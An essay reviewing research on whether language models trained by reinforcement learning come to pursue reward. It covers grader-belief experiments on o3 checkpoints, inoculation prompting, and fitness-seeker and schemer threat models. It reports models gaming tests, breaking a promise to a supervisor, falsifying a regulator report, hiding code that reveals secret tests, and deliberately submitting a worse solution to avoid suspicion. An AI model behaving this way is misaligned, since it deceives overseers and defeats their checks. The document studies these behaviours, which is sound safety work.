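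Sripada's conclusion depends on what he means by competence. An agent acts knowingly if it can accurately predict the reward its actions will bring, and competently if it makes no mistakes in acting on those predictions. An animal that had come to like grapes for their own sake, and chose them knowing that cheese would bring more reward, would count as making a mistake. Sripada is therefore assuming that reward is the standard for the animal's choices, which Turner denies. Sripada also allows that people become attached to new objects. In his example, someone who enjoys sport and time with Dad and friends comes to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and the team becomes a source of reward signals. Even on his view, a fan wants the Lions to win and may never think about the signals.

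All these accounts start from reward, and two kinds of evidence suggest that they leave something out. The first is genetic. *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined results for 17,804 traits and found that genetic differences explained about 49 per cent of the variation between people on average. Other twin studies have found substantial genetic influence on political and religious attitudes. These findings count against the idea that everyone starts with the same few rewards and gets all their different values from experience. They don't show that genes specify values directly, since genes might instead make company, novelty or safety more rewarding for some people than for others.

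The other is that people learn many values from each other. A child may hear that slavery is wrong long before meeting anyone affected by it, and may keep that belief for life without any obvious reward. Some of this learning may depend on approval, which Byrnes counts among the brain's rewards. But approval can't explain why one society praises revenge and another forgiveness, because the reward could be the same in both. To explain the difference, we need to know what the people around the child already value.

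The word "proxy" also applies differently to learning from other people than to learning by reward. When parents try to teach a child honesty, they want her to copy the honesty they already have. If she learns only to avoid being caught in a lie, she ends up with a poor substitute for what they were trying to teach. She might see it that way herself if she admires their honesty and wants to be like them.

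## Whether trained language models pursue reward

Developers now train language models on many coding problems, and a program called a grader scores the answers. Suppose one problem asks for a function that sorts dates, and the grader gives a reward of 1 if the function passes five tests. One model writes a function that recognises the five test inputs and returns the right answer to each, but can't sort any other dates. Another writes a function that works, but only because it expects the grader to reward working functions. A third finds the file where the training program stores the score and changes it to 1. All three receive the full reward, although the first may not be pursuing it.

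### Three ways to earn the same reward

The first model is specification gaming, which means it earns high reward through a solution the designer did not intend. A system can do this without representing reward. For example, a program learning to play a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. The second model is reward-seeking, because its beliefs about what the grader favours guide what it does, and the third pursues the reward number itself.

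Turner relied on a similar distinction in December 2025, when he returned to his argument that reward need not become a learner's goal. Language models were cheating on their tasks so often that people asked him whether he had been wrong. He replied that "reward hacking", the usual term for such cheating, had covered both specification gaming and what he calls reward optimization since Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by making its reward function always return the largest possible number. He thinks nearly all the cheating observed so far is specification gaming, which his argument never ruled out. He also counts a system as optimizing reward when it simply chooses an action because it will bring the most reward, and he says nobody knows how to test for this reliably.

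Behaviour in training is a poor test of whether a model pursues reward, because the grader usually rewards what the designer wants. In those cases, a model that wants to help the user and a model that wants the grader's approval will write the same function and receive the same update. Even when a model exploits the grader's mistakes, the cause could be a narrow habit of copying out test answers, a desire for the grader's approval, or a long-term goal that the model can pursue only if it gets through training.

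The reasoning that models write before they answer is limited evidence of whether they pursue reward. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner sees four possible explanations. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating things it has read about AI systems, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself. Models may also keep track of a grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic from a monitor that reads the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

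### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an experiment on language models that resembles outcome devaluation in rats. They changed what the models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and they use "grader" to include both the program that scores answers in training and an evaluator or monitor that might assess the model later.

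Telling a model what the grader wants does not work well, because capable models often assume the statement is a test. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the models' parameters. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each belief, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers, all set in a world where the belief was true. They trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described what graders and people preferred but never how AI systems behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

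The researchers first tried changing one belief at a time, which failed. They had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, to please OpenAI's leadership. They then gave it documents claiming that European law required list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law and began using them. A model that cares only about users could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

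To prevent this, the researchers described two parties who disagreed. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, the longer alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

gap = R(grader favours f, users favour the alternative) − R(grader favours the alternative, users favour f)

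where f is the feature, here list comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that contain it. If 70 per cent of the first copy's answers and 40 per cent of the second's contained list comprehensions, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would produce a negative gap, and a model that ignored both parties would produce a gap near zero. Because a rate close to 0 or 1 has little room to move, the researchers usually compared log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of the rates themselves.

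They also tested two other harmless style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. They set the grader against OpenAI's leadership as well as users, and against European law as a control.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For the grader version, the gap between grader and users on list comprehensions was 81 points. Results for the user version were less clear, and on three other sets of tasks it leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers offer several explanations, including that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. All three versions had learned whom to please from a modest number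 of examples, so success with them does not guarantee that the method can detect a motive that formed over a long training run.

### What the checkpoints did

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

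The results behind this average vary by task. The probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was practically 1 on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise. It was 0.658 on longer programming exercises, which is weak evidence of any change, and 0.171 on a set of tasks built around ethical dilemmas, where the gap more likely shrank. The researchers don't know why the tasks differ, but they suggest that models may recall the documents less often in some settings.

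The task with the promise was also a more serious test than quotation marks. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming job, but to get access to the tool it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The researchers gave one copy of the model documents in which the grader rewards finishing the job at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

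| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Both beliefs changed at once, so the gap measures how much more the grader influenced the model than the leadership did. Before learning from the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time. The belief that the grader rewarded finishing left that rate roughly unchanged, while the belief that it rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the model more likely to consider it. In a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report to a regulator, the gap was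 again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The late checkpoint sometimes made the choice explicitly in its reasoning. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the tests would fail if it kept its word, then made the promise and broke it. In another, about quotation marks, it recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations. The second is weaker evidence of a preference for the grader because the model wasn't considering the conflict, though thinking of the grader first is arguably part of reward-seeking.

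A further test used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For list comprehensions on short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before this training to 86 afterwards. The gap for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why either model shifted towards the grader's preference on list comprehensions.

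### How much the experiment can bear

The gap could also have grown because later checkpoints thought about the documents more, which they did. On ten of the task sets, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the early checkpoint referred to the preferences in the documents about 1 per cent of the time and the late one 11 per cent. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one party's preference correctly and got none wrong. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But on those ten task sets, this filter left no more than 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison depends on little data. Another possible cause is that graders may seem more relevant to programming than users do. The researchers wanted to test this by setting the grader against Python's official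 style guide, but had not yet done so.

Training on the documents also changes the models in unintended ways. The gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to edit tests did so in only 2 per cent of runs after training on the documents, no more often than the ordinary version. It still cheated in other ways, such as writing code that gave the wrong answer where an impossible test required it, and it passed that test in 39 per cent of runs, compared with 16 per cent for the ordinary version. The method relies on the assumption that training on the documents leaves the model's motives unchanged.

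The evidence about growth during training comes from a single run of one model, on mostly short tasks. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, because both would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed. The result doesn't show that the grader was the strongest influence on the late checkpoint either, because the researchers compared it with only three other influences and left out, for example, the written rules OpenAI publishes for its models.

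Even so, the result is hard to explain if these models had learned only fixed habits. A habit of breaking promises to finish jobs would have persisted when the models' beliefs about the grader changed, much as the overtrained rats kept pressing for pellets that had made them ill.

### Turner's predictions

Turner still expects that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to nudge Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's figures, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against the idea that a model will change its own stored score, at least for a model of that period. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking in the wider sense, because a model can be strongly motivated by what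 a grader rewards without ever changing the grader's code.

He has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that a system wouldn't know about reward early enough in training for reward to become its main goal. He now accepts that language models have already learned about reward from text, so they may have thoughts about it that training updates could strengthen. He also suspects that models have learned from text that clever AI systems pursue reward, and that they may come to act the same way. He therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise on its own.

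He has published criteria for deciding whether he is wrong. The table compares his first prediction with the 2026 experiment.

| What would refute the prediction | What the experiment found |
|---|---|
| A peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory, or a credible replication | Probably met, since OpenAI researchers are among the authors |
| Given a clear choice, the system takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across diverse tasks | Met at most in one setting |
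| The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations | Largely met for the o3 checkpoints, though training on the documents came afterwards |
| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it | Not met |

The figure of 87 per cent doesn't satisfy the second criterion, because the model in that condition believed that finishing the job would also earn the reward, so it gave up honesty but not the task. The opposite condition comes closer. The late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it kept its promise in 91 per cent of runs, although this left the job undone. But this is one setting, and the model may have had some regard for promises anyway. In separate tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints examined acted to please the grader in only 39 to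 42 per cent of transcripts. The choices of style don't bear on the second criterion, because a program works equally well with single or double quotation marks.

The last criterion is the most clearly unmet. A model that breaks a promise to a supervisor, or switches its quotation marks, is producing what the grader rewards, not interfering with how the grader works. Højmark and colleagues mention two reported cases that come closer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its submissions that would reveal a task's secret tests. A Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the right answers handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. Both cases involve deception about a score, but they are incidents in which nobody gave the models the repeated choice between reward and task that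 Turner's criteria describe.

Turner's criteria are stricter than his own definition of a reward optimizer, which requires only that a system reliably prefer reward to completing the task. A model could meet that definition indefinitely by working out what graders like, without tampering with anything, and never contradict his prediction. So the experiment doesn't refute Turner's prediction, but the lack of a refutation is no evidence against the kind of reward-seeking that the experiment measured.

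Turner's second prediction is even harder to refute, because doing so requires refuting the first and also finding evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could replicate the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, show that it persists after they remove the stereotype, or trace it to reinforcement learning alone. All the models in the 2026 experiment had ordinary pretraining. The growth between checkpoints suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened an interest in graders, but that interest could have originally come from pretraining text, as Turner now thinks possible.

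### Why training might favour an interest in reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way of thinking about this in December 2025, which they call the behavioral selection model. They start from the chain of causes that leads from a model's action to a score, then to an update, and finally to influence over what the model does after release. They ask which patterns of thought would lead to actions that preserve those same patterns. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three prominent answers:

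- Fitness-seekers want that influence for its own sake, or want something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers want the influence as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as flattering the user and copying out test answers, that happen to add up to high reward.

At their best, all three produce the same behaviour in training, and all of them would cheat when cheating is rewarded. Later, their behaviour differs. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to raise its score, while a kludge would probably not manage a strategy unlike anything in its training. The follow-up post concedes that the model leaves out what an AI might come to want through reflection, and that reflection could be the main cause of its motives. The model also leaves out the influence of culture.

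Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that reward has no special claim among the goals in the first group. A system might instead want each of its actions to receive as much reinforcement as possible. In basic policy-gradient methods that depends on the return from time t onwards,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the r terms are the rewards at successive steps and γ discounts later ones. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, a set of actions that share that reward. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, and a system that wants reward for the episode behaves just like one that wants return for each action. If developers also scored individual steps, the two could diverge, because an action might raise its own return at the expense of the others.

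A system might instead want to keep its influence after release, whether or not this brings reward. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that might distinguish such a system from a reward-seeker. Developers truthfully offer a system control over its own training in an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers might then decide not to release it. A system that wanted influence would decline the offer to avoid discovery. Turner's criteria are based on attempts to influence the reward signal, so they would not identify this second system, although it would have worked for high reward throughout training.

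The case for fitness-seekers rests largely on simplicity. One goal applies in every situation, so updates from many different tasks can strengthen it. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, from its long-term goal to the need to do well in training, and this step might weaken if it never changes what the system does. But the advantage over a kludge may be smaller than this suggests, because a model that wants a high score still has to learn how to sort dates, and wanting the score does little to help it learn that.

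*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, tries to make the argument about many tasks precise with a toy model. On each attempt at a task, a system either reasons about reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and whichever earns more becomes more common. The dynamics resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

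where p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, r₁ is the average reward for those attempts, and r₀ is the average for the rest.

Suppose p starts at 2 per cent, with r₁ = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.6. If those averages stayed fixed, p would pass 50 per cent after about 13 units of time. But if the task-specific skills improve and close the gap at a steady rate over the first 5 units, p levels off at about 4 per cent. Now suppose the system also trains on ten other similar tasks, each of which shifts the log-odds of p on the first task by half as much as the first task does. Then p levels off at about 65 per cent. Reasoning about reward becomes more common than not because, in this example, the habit carries over between tasks and the task-specific skills do not.

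In the post's simulations, reward-seeking can prevail even when it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The relation between its initial rarity and the variety needed is roughly a power law. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The second assumption resembles Turner's earlier point about mazes and sonnets. Readers of the post objected that the model includes no penalty for learning a skill, and that other skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over between tasks. If general reasoning about the task carries over just as well, varied training might favour that instead.

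The o3 result, in which reward-seeking grew during a large training run, fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because nobody compared runs with more and less varied tasks. The post suggests making this comparison with small models in which researchers can measure how well each kind of reasoning transfers. Researchers would also need to study the models' starting points. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. Two models could therefore go through identical training and differ in how much they pursue reward, because one was more likely to reason about graders when training began.

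### Reward as one value among several

Systems that care about reward will probably care about other things too. Redwood Research expects real fitness-seekers to have mixed motives, and the gaps in the 2026 experiment are consistent with this. Even the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise in 13 per cent of runs when it believed the grader wanted the promise broken. The original gap of 33 points for gpt-oss-120b also fell far short of what complete obedience to the grader would produce. A model might also think about graders on coding tasks, which resemble its training, but hardly at all in conversation.

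The behavior of such a system when nobody is grading it depends on how its interest in reward combines with its other values. It might always act on the possibility that it is in training, however remote that seems, in which case its other values would have little effect. Or its interest in reward might weaken as it becomes more confident that no grader is present. It would then become more honest if it also had some honesty, and more dangerous if it had some desire for power. Redwood Research thinks that even a slight long-term desire for power could matter, because a system may find chances to act on it while giving up almost no reward.

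Mixed motives also affect what counts as a "proxy". Højmark and colleagues call the reward process itself an undesirable proxy, judging it by what the developers intend. By that standard, an interest in the grader's approval is another thing that accompanied the intended behaviour in training, like the redness of the doors in the maze. Judged by the model's own aims, whether a behaviour is a proxy can vary from one behaviour to the next. Insofar as the late checkpoint kept its promise because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, its honesty was a proxy for approval, and it dropped that honesty when the belief changed. A behaviour that stayed the same whatever the model believed about the grader would not be a proxy for reward in this sense, even if reward had produced it.

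The usual remedy for a learned proxy may also fail here. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels helped because running right no longer always earned the reward. There is no equivalent change for an interest in the grader's approval. Developers can add new tasks and correct the grader's mistakes, but a system that accurately predicts the corrected grader will still receive full reward, so the updates won't weaken that interest.

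## How training conditions other than reward change what is learned

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) discusses addressing a grader's mistakes by adding a model that scores answers and a monitor that reads the reasoning behind them. Both become part of the reward, so the trained model maximizes a new reward that has gaps of its own. The problem remains that "the reward we give it is not the reward we want". On this description, a more accurate reward should bring what a model learns closer to what its developers intend.

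Turner describes reward as strengthening whatever thinking produced the rewarded action. The reward's accuracy still matters, because it determines which actions training strengthens. But two models could earn the same reward for the same answers and learn different things if they used different reasoning or were given different instructions. Several groups ran relevant experiments in 2025.

### Rewarding only honest answers

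Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to train a model to cheat without reinforcing any cheating answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems whose test cases always included one that was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three integers, and a test claimed that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 was 20. A model can pass such a test only by writing code that returns the wrong answer the test expects, which the researchers called special-casing and counted as a hack.

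They made the training data in three steps:

1. They added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's request, telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. Under this prompt it hacked 28 per cent of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and discarded any hacks that remained. A language model did the judging, and Azarbal found two or three hacks by hand that it had missed. This left 146 answers.
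3. They deleted the system prompt and trained the model to reproduce the honest answers as responses to the bare problems.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate chosen text. This resembles a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for each answer researchers keep and 0 for each one they discard.

On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, hacking fell, as one would expect after practice on honest answers.

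The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. The model mentioned the test cases in 50 per cent of the 146 answers, said it intended to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In the problem about the smallest integer, it considered a workaround for the faulty test and then wrote the correct function. Training on these answers with the prompt deleted taught the model to think about workarounds without being asked.

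Some invented numbers show how honest answers could increase hacking. Suppose that the model originally thinks about passing tests on 5 per cent of problems, and that it hacks 40 per cent of the time when it does and 5 per cent when it doesn't. Its overall hack rate is

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 7 per cent.

Now suppose training halves both hack rates but raises the share of test-focused reasoning to 32 per cent, as in the data. The overall rate becomes

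0.32 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.025 ≈ 8 per cent.

The model is now more honest after either kind of reasoning, but it hacks more often overall because it more often reasons in the way that leads to hacking.

The effect depended on the starting model. After training on the same honest answers without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates, hacked less. A commenter suggested that a model that already thinks about hacking learns little from the reasoning in those answers and more from their honest endings. Deleting the prompt still led to more hacking than keeping it in every model.

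### The dispute over what this shows

Turner called the result a win for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and said the view had helped him predict the result. Commenters on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* questioned how much credit the view deserved. Oliver Daniels pointed out that safety researchers were discussing models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. Another commenter answered that in those cases the wrong reasons help a model earn reward, whereas here thinking about special-casing didn't help the model earn reward, and the model learned it as a reflex.

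The experiment supports a claim about written reasoning much more directly than it supports Turner's 2022 claim, which was about the computation inside the network. The model was trained to reproduce text that included its own written reasoning, so it unsurprisingly came to write more reasoning of that kind. But an update makes whatever change to the network most easily raises the probability of the text, and that could strengthen a different computation from the one that originally wrote it.

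Several people suggested removing the reasoning and training on the code alone. If hacking no longer rose, the written reasoning would be the cause. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable.

Another worry was that the filter might remove problems that invite hacking, leaving problems on which talk of hacking never leads to hacking. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this risk. If the model hacks 80 per cent of the time on a problem, the chance of at least one honest answer in ten independent attempts is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

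"Perfect" in the title describes only the final code. A developer who doesn't want a model to contemplate cheating would say that many of the 146 answers were mislabelled. Someone who sees learned values as copies of reward can therefore accept the result and ask for a reward that also covers reasoning. That reply is fair, but it makes accuracy depend on why the model acted as well as what it did, which is the factor Turner wanted to add. Such a reward is also hard to implement, because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it.

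Azarbal and her colleagues tested only one set of coding problems and a multiple-choice version of it. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why the leading models hack today.

### The same answers under a different instruction

Deleting an instruction made an unwanted behaviour spread, so adding one might limit the spread. Two groups published tests of this idea in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers that showed both a useful skill and an unwanted behaviour. They added to each training prompt an instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed the instruction at test time.

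The table lists the four settings. The last column shows the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation.

| Unwanted behaviour in the training answers | What the added instruction asked for | Result without the instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Code of exactly that kind | Less hacking and more correct solutions | 0.57 |
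| Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Higher scores for those reviews | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy | 0.90 |
| Agreeing with a user's answer to a maths problem | Treating the user's answer as correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of skill | 0.57 |
| Rude replies to Reddit posts | A rude reply | Four of five instructions reduced harassment | 0.69 |

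Every training answer in the coding setting was a hack, but with two of the four instructions, the model Qwen 2 wrote more correct solutions after training than before. It had presumably learned from the hacks how to follow instructions and write Python, without learning to hack. Unrelated instructions, such as not using C#, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts does not alone explain the result.

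Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals. Ordinarily the model picks up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The office robot's update contained a factor 1 − p, where p was the probability the robot already gave to its action. We can treat the choice of Spanish as a single decision of the same kind. If the model would choose Spanish 2 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent of the time with it, the instruction reduces the factor from 0.98 to 0.05, making the push towards Spanish about a twentieth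 as large. Capitals are still unexpected, so training continues to strengthen them.

The same group studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this bad behavior for three datasets, one of which contained only eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code. A control prompt that resembled a working one but did not mention the flaw in the code did not reduce the bad behavior.

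MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned to cheat on their tasks also misbehaved in other settings. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear, even though the grader accepted cheating in both cases.

These results are compatible with the idea that accuracy is what matters, even though the graders and the training answers did not improve, because accuracy is relative to the request. Code that works only on one test is a bad answer to "solve this problem" but a good answer to a request for code that works only on one test. Wichers and colleagues likewise describe their method as changing the instructions to fit the feedback when the feedback is too hard to fix.

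This explains why the method could work but not why some accurate instructions work and others fail. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, while the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" did much worse, even though both describe the training answers about equally well. The correlations in the table suggest that the instruction's effect on the model during training matters, but they are far from perfect, and some instructions that produced a lot of agreement before training were poor inoculations.

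### Where inoculation fails

An instruction may also work by tying a behaviour to a cue, so that the model still learns the behaviour but doesn't show it when the cue is absent. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Conditional misalignment*, where they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. The model gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, such as a request to pay attention to the tone and context of a post. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back its wider misbehaviour, though they had never used that sentence in training and it mentions only insecure code.

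A developer who tested such a model only with its usual prompt would conclude that training had not changed its values. A safer conclusion is that training changed which situations bring out the bad behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues report other limits. Developers have to know about an unwanted behaviour before they can instruct the model to do it. In two of the settings, preliminary tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. In two of the six models they checked, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

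### When the reward is wrong

A faulty grader can still do harm. *Steering RL Training* describes an environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, earns reward for solving programming problems but can also overwrite the function that runs the tests. Reinforcement learning led it to exploit this loophole, although nobody had shown it how or told it to. The researchers judge possible remedies against a run without the loophole, where the reward is correct. A remedy succeeds if it brings hacking down to the level of that run without making the model worse at programming.

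However, a loophole doesn't always have the same effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit faulty graders very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After supervised training on some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models became more likely to use exploits they had not seen, and they generalized this way much more readily than the Qwen models. So the same mistake in the reward can teach one model a specific exploit while making another more likely to cheat in general.

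Theory gives a further reason to worry about small errors. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the source of the machine that never leaves its stepping stone, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show how a reward could come to contain that particular error. They distinguish the true reward r of a state, which is what a person wants for its own sake, from its value V, which also counts the reward likely to follow. A stepping stone can be unpleasant in itself and still have a high value because it leads somewhere good. They study a proxy that mixes the two,

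r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V

where β is the degree of mixing.

Suppose the machine starts in an ordinary state and has a 1 in 15 chance at each step of reaching the stepping stone. From there it can go on to the goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state. The stepping stone costs 1 and the goal is worth 20. With β = 0.15, and with value measured relative to the ordinary state, the numbers are:

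| State | Average steps per round trip | True reward r | Value V | Proxy reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | 1 | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
| Goal | 1 | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

A machine that keeps making round trips earns a true reward of (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12 per step, and a proxy reward of about 1.26. Staying on the stepping stone earns a higher proxy reward, 1.66 per step, but a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, staying earns the higher proxy reward once β passes about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing can cause this switch if the goal is valuable enough and the ordinary state lasts long enough.

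Such mixing can arise when developers learn a reward from people's choices. A person comparing two short clips of a machine at work may prefer the one that ends on the stepping stone because the goal is close. The usual method assumes that people judge only the reward inside each clip, so it assigns reward to the stepping stone itself. In an idealized case with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward is V plus a constant.

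In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the reward model scored that position highly. The agent could hold that position indefinitely, but finishing the level would have ended the game.

A dog trainer can avoid this problem with shaping by no longer giving treats for lifted paws once the dog can do more. Ng, Harada and Russell also published a mathematical remedy in 1999. In its simplest form, the bonus for each move is Φ(new state) − Φ(old state), where Φ measures progress. Moving up to the stepping stone adds a bonus, moving back subtracts the same amount, and staying there adds nothing.

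The theorem does not establish whether training would produce a policy that maximizes the proxy. An agent that learned early to head for keys might never discover how much reward the top rung gives. But once an agent lingers there, it receives reward at every further step, and updates strengthen its tendency to stay. At that point both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

### Fitting desires to reward

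In 2025 Steven Byrnes described the choice between these dangers as a question of how closely an AI's desires should fit its reward function. He was considering a future system that keeps learning to estimate how rewarding its plans will be, as he thinks the brain does. The longer such a system learns, the better its desires fit the reward function, including the function's errors. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the system may come to want approval that it forces people to give. Byrnes compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its data so closely that it reproduces the noise.

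Limiting the updates would reduce that danger but create another. The office robot might stop learning before the person first presses the button for a letter, and so never acquire the habit of binning letters. It might also stop before it learns to leave gloves alone. Its desires would then depend on which trials came early, and might not determine what it should do in situations it had never met. Byrnes offers no simple solution. Stopping all such learning at a fixed time seems too crude to him, and if developers prevent only certain updates, they have to decide which ones.

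In his account, errors in the reward matter most when learning continues long enough, and explores widely enough, for a system to find them. The order of experience and the system's early reasoning matter most when learning stops sooner or the system avoids situations that would change it. How much a modern language model depends on its early training is still an open question. A commenter on the perfect-labels experiment proposed testing this directly by continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards, always discarding hacks, to see whether the extra hacking disappears. If it did, the early reasoning would have had only a temporary effect.

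A developer who finds a model special-casing its tests would check different things under the two descriptions. If the grader accepted such code during training, its error explains why the habit spread, and the developer should correct the grader first. If the grader always rejected it, the developer would do better to examine the model's reasoning and the prompts that produced its training data. Correcting the grader also doesn't show how far the habit has already spread, which may depend on the instructions the model received during training.

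## What remains of the bounded-learner argument

The original argument faltered because "the goal" meant what the designer wants in one premise and what the reward measures in another. We can rebuild it by using the designer's intention as the standard throughout, and without the word "proxy":

1. On the training cases, many different learned values would earn the same reward, or nearly the same.
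2. Reward alone therefore does not determine which of them forms. That also depends on the concepts the learner starts with, the cases it meets and the order in which it meets them.
3. In some situations unlike training, these values lead to different behaviour, and some of that behaviour is not what the designer intended.

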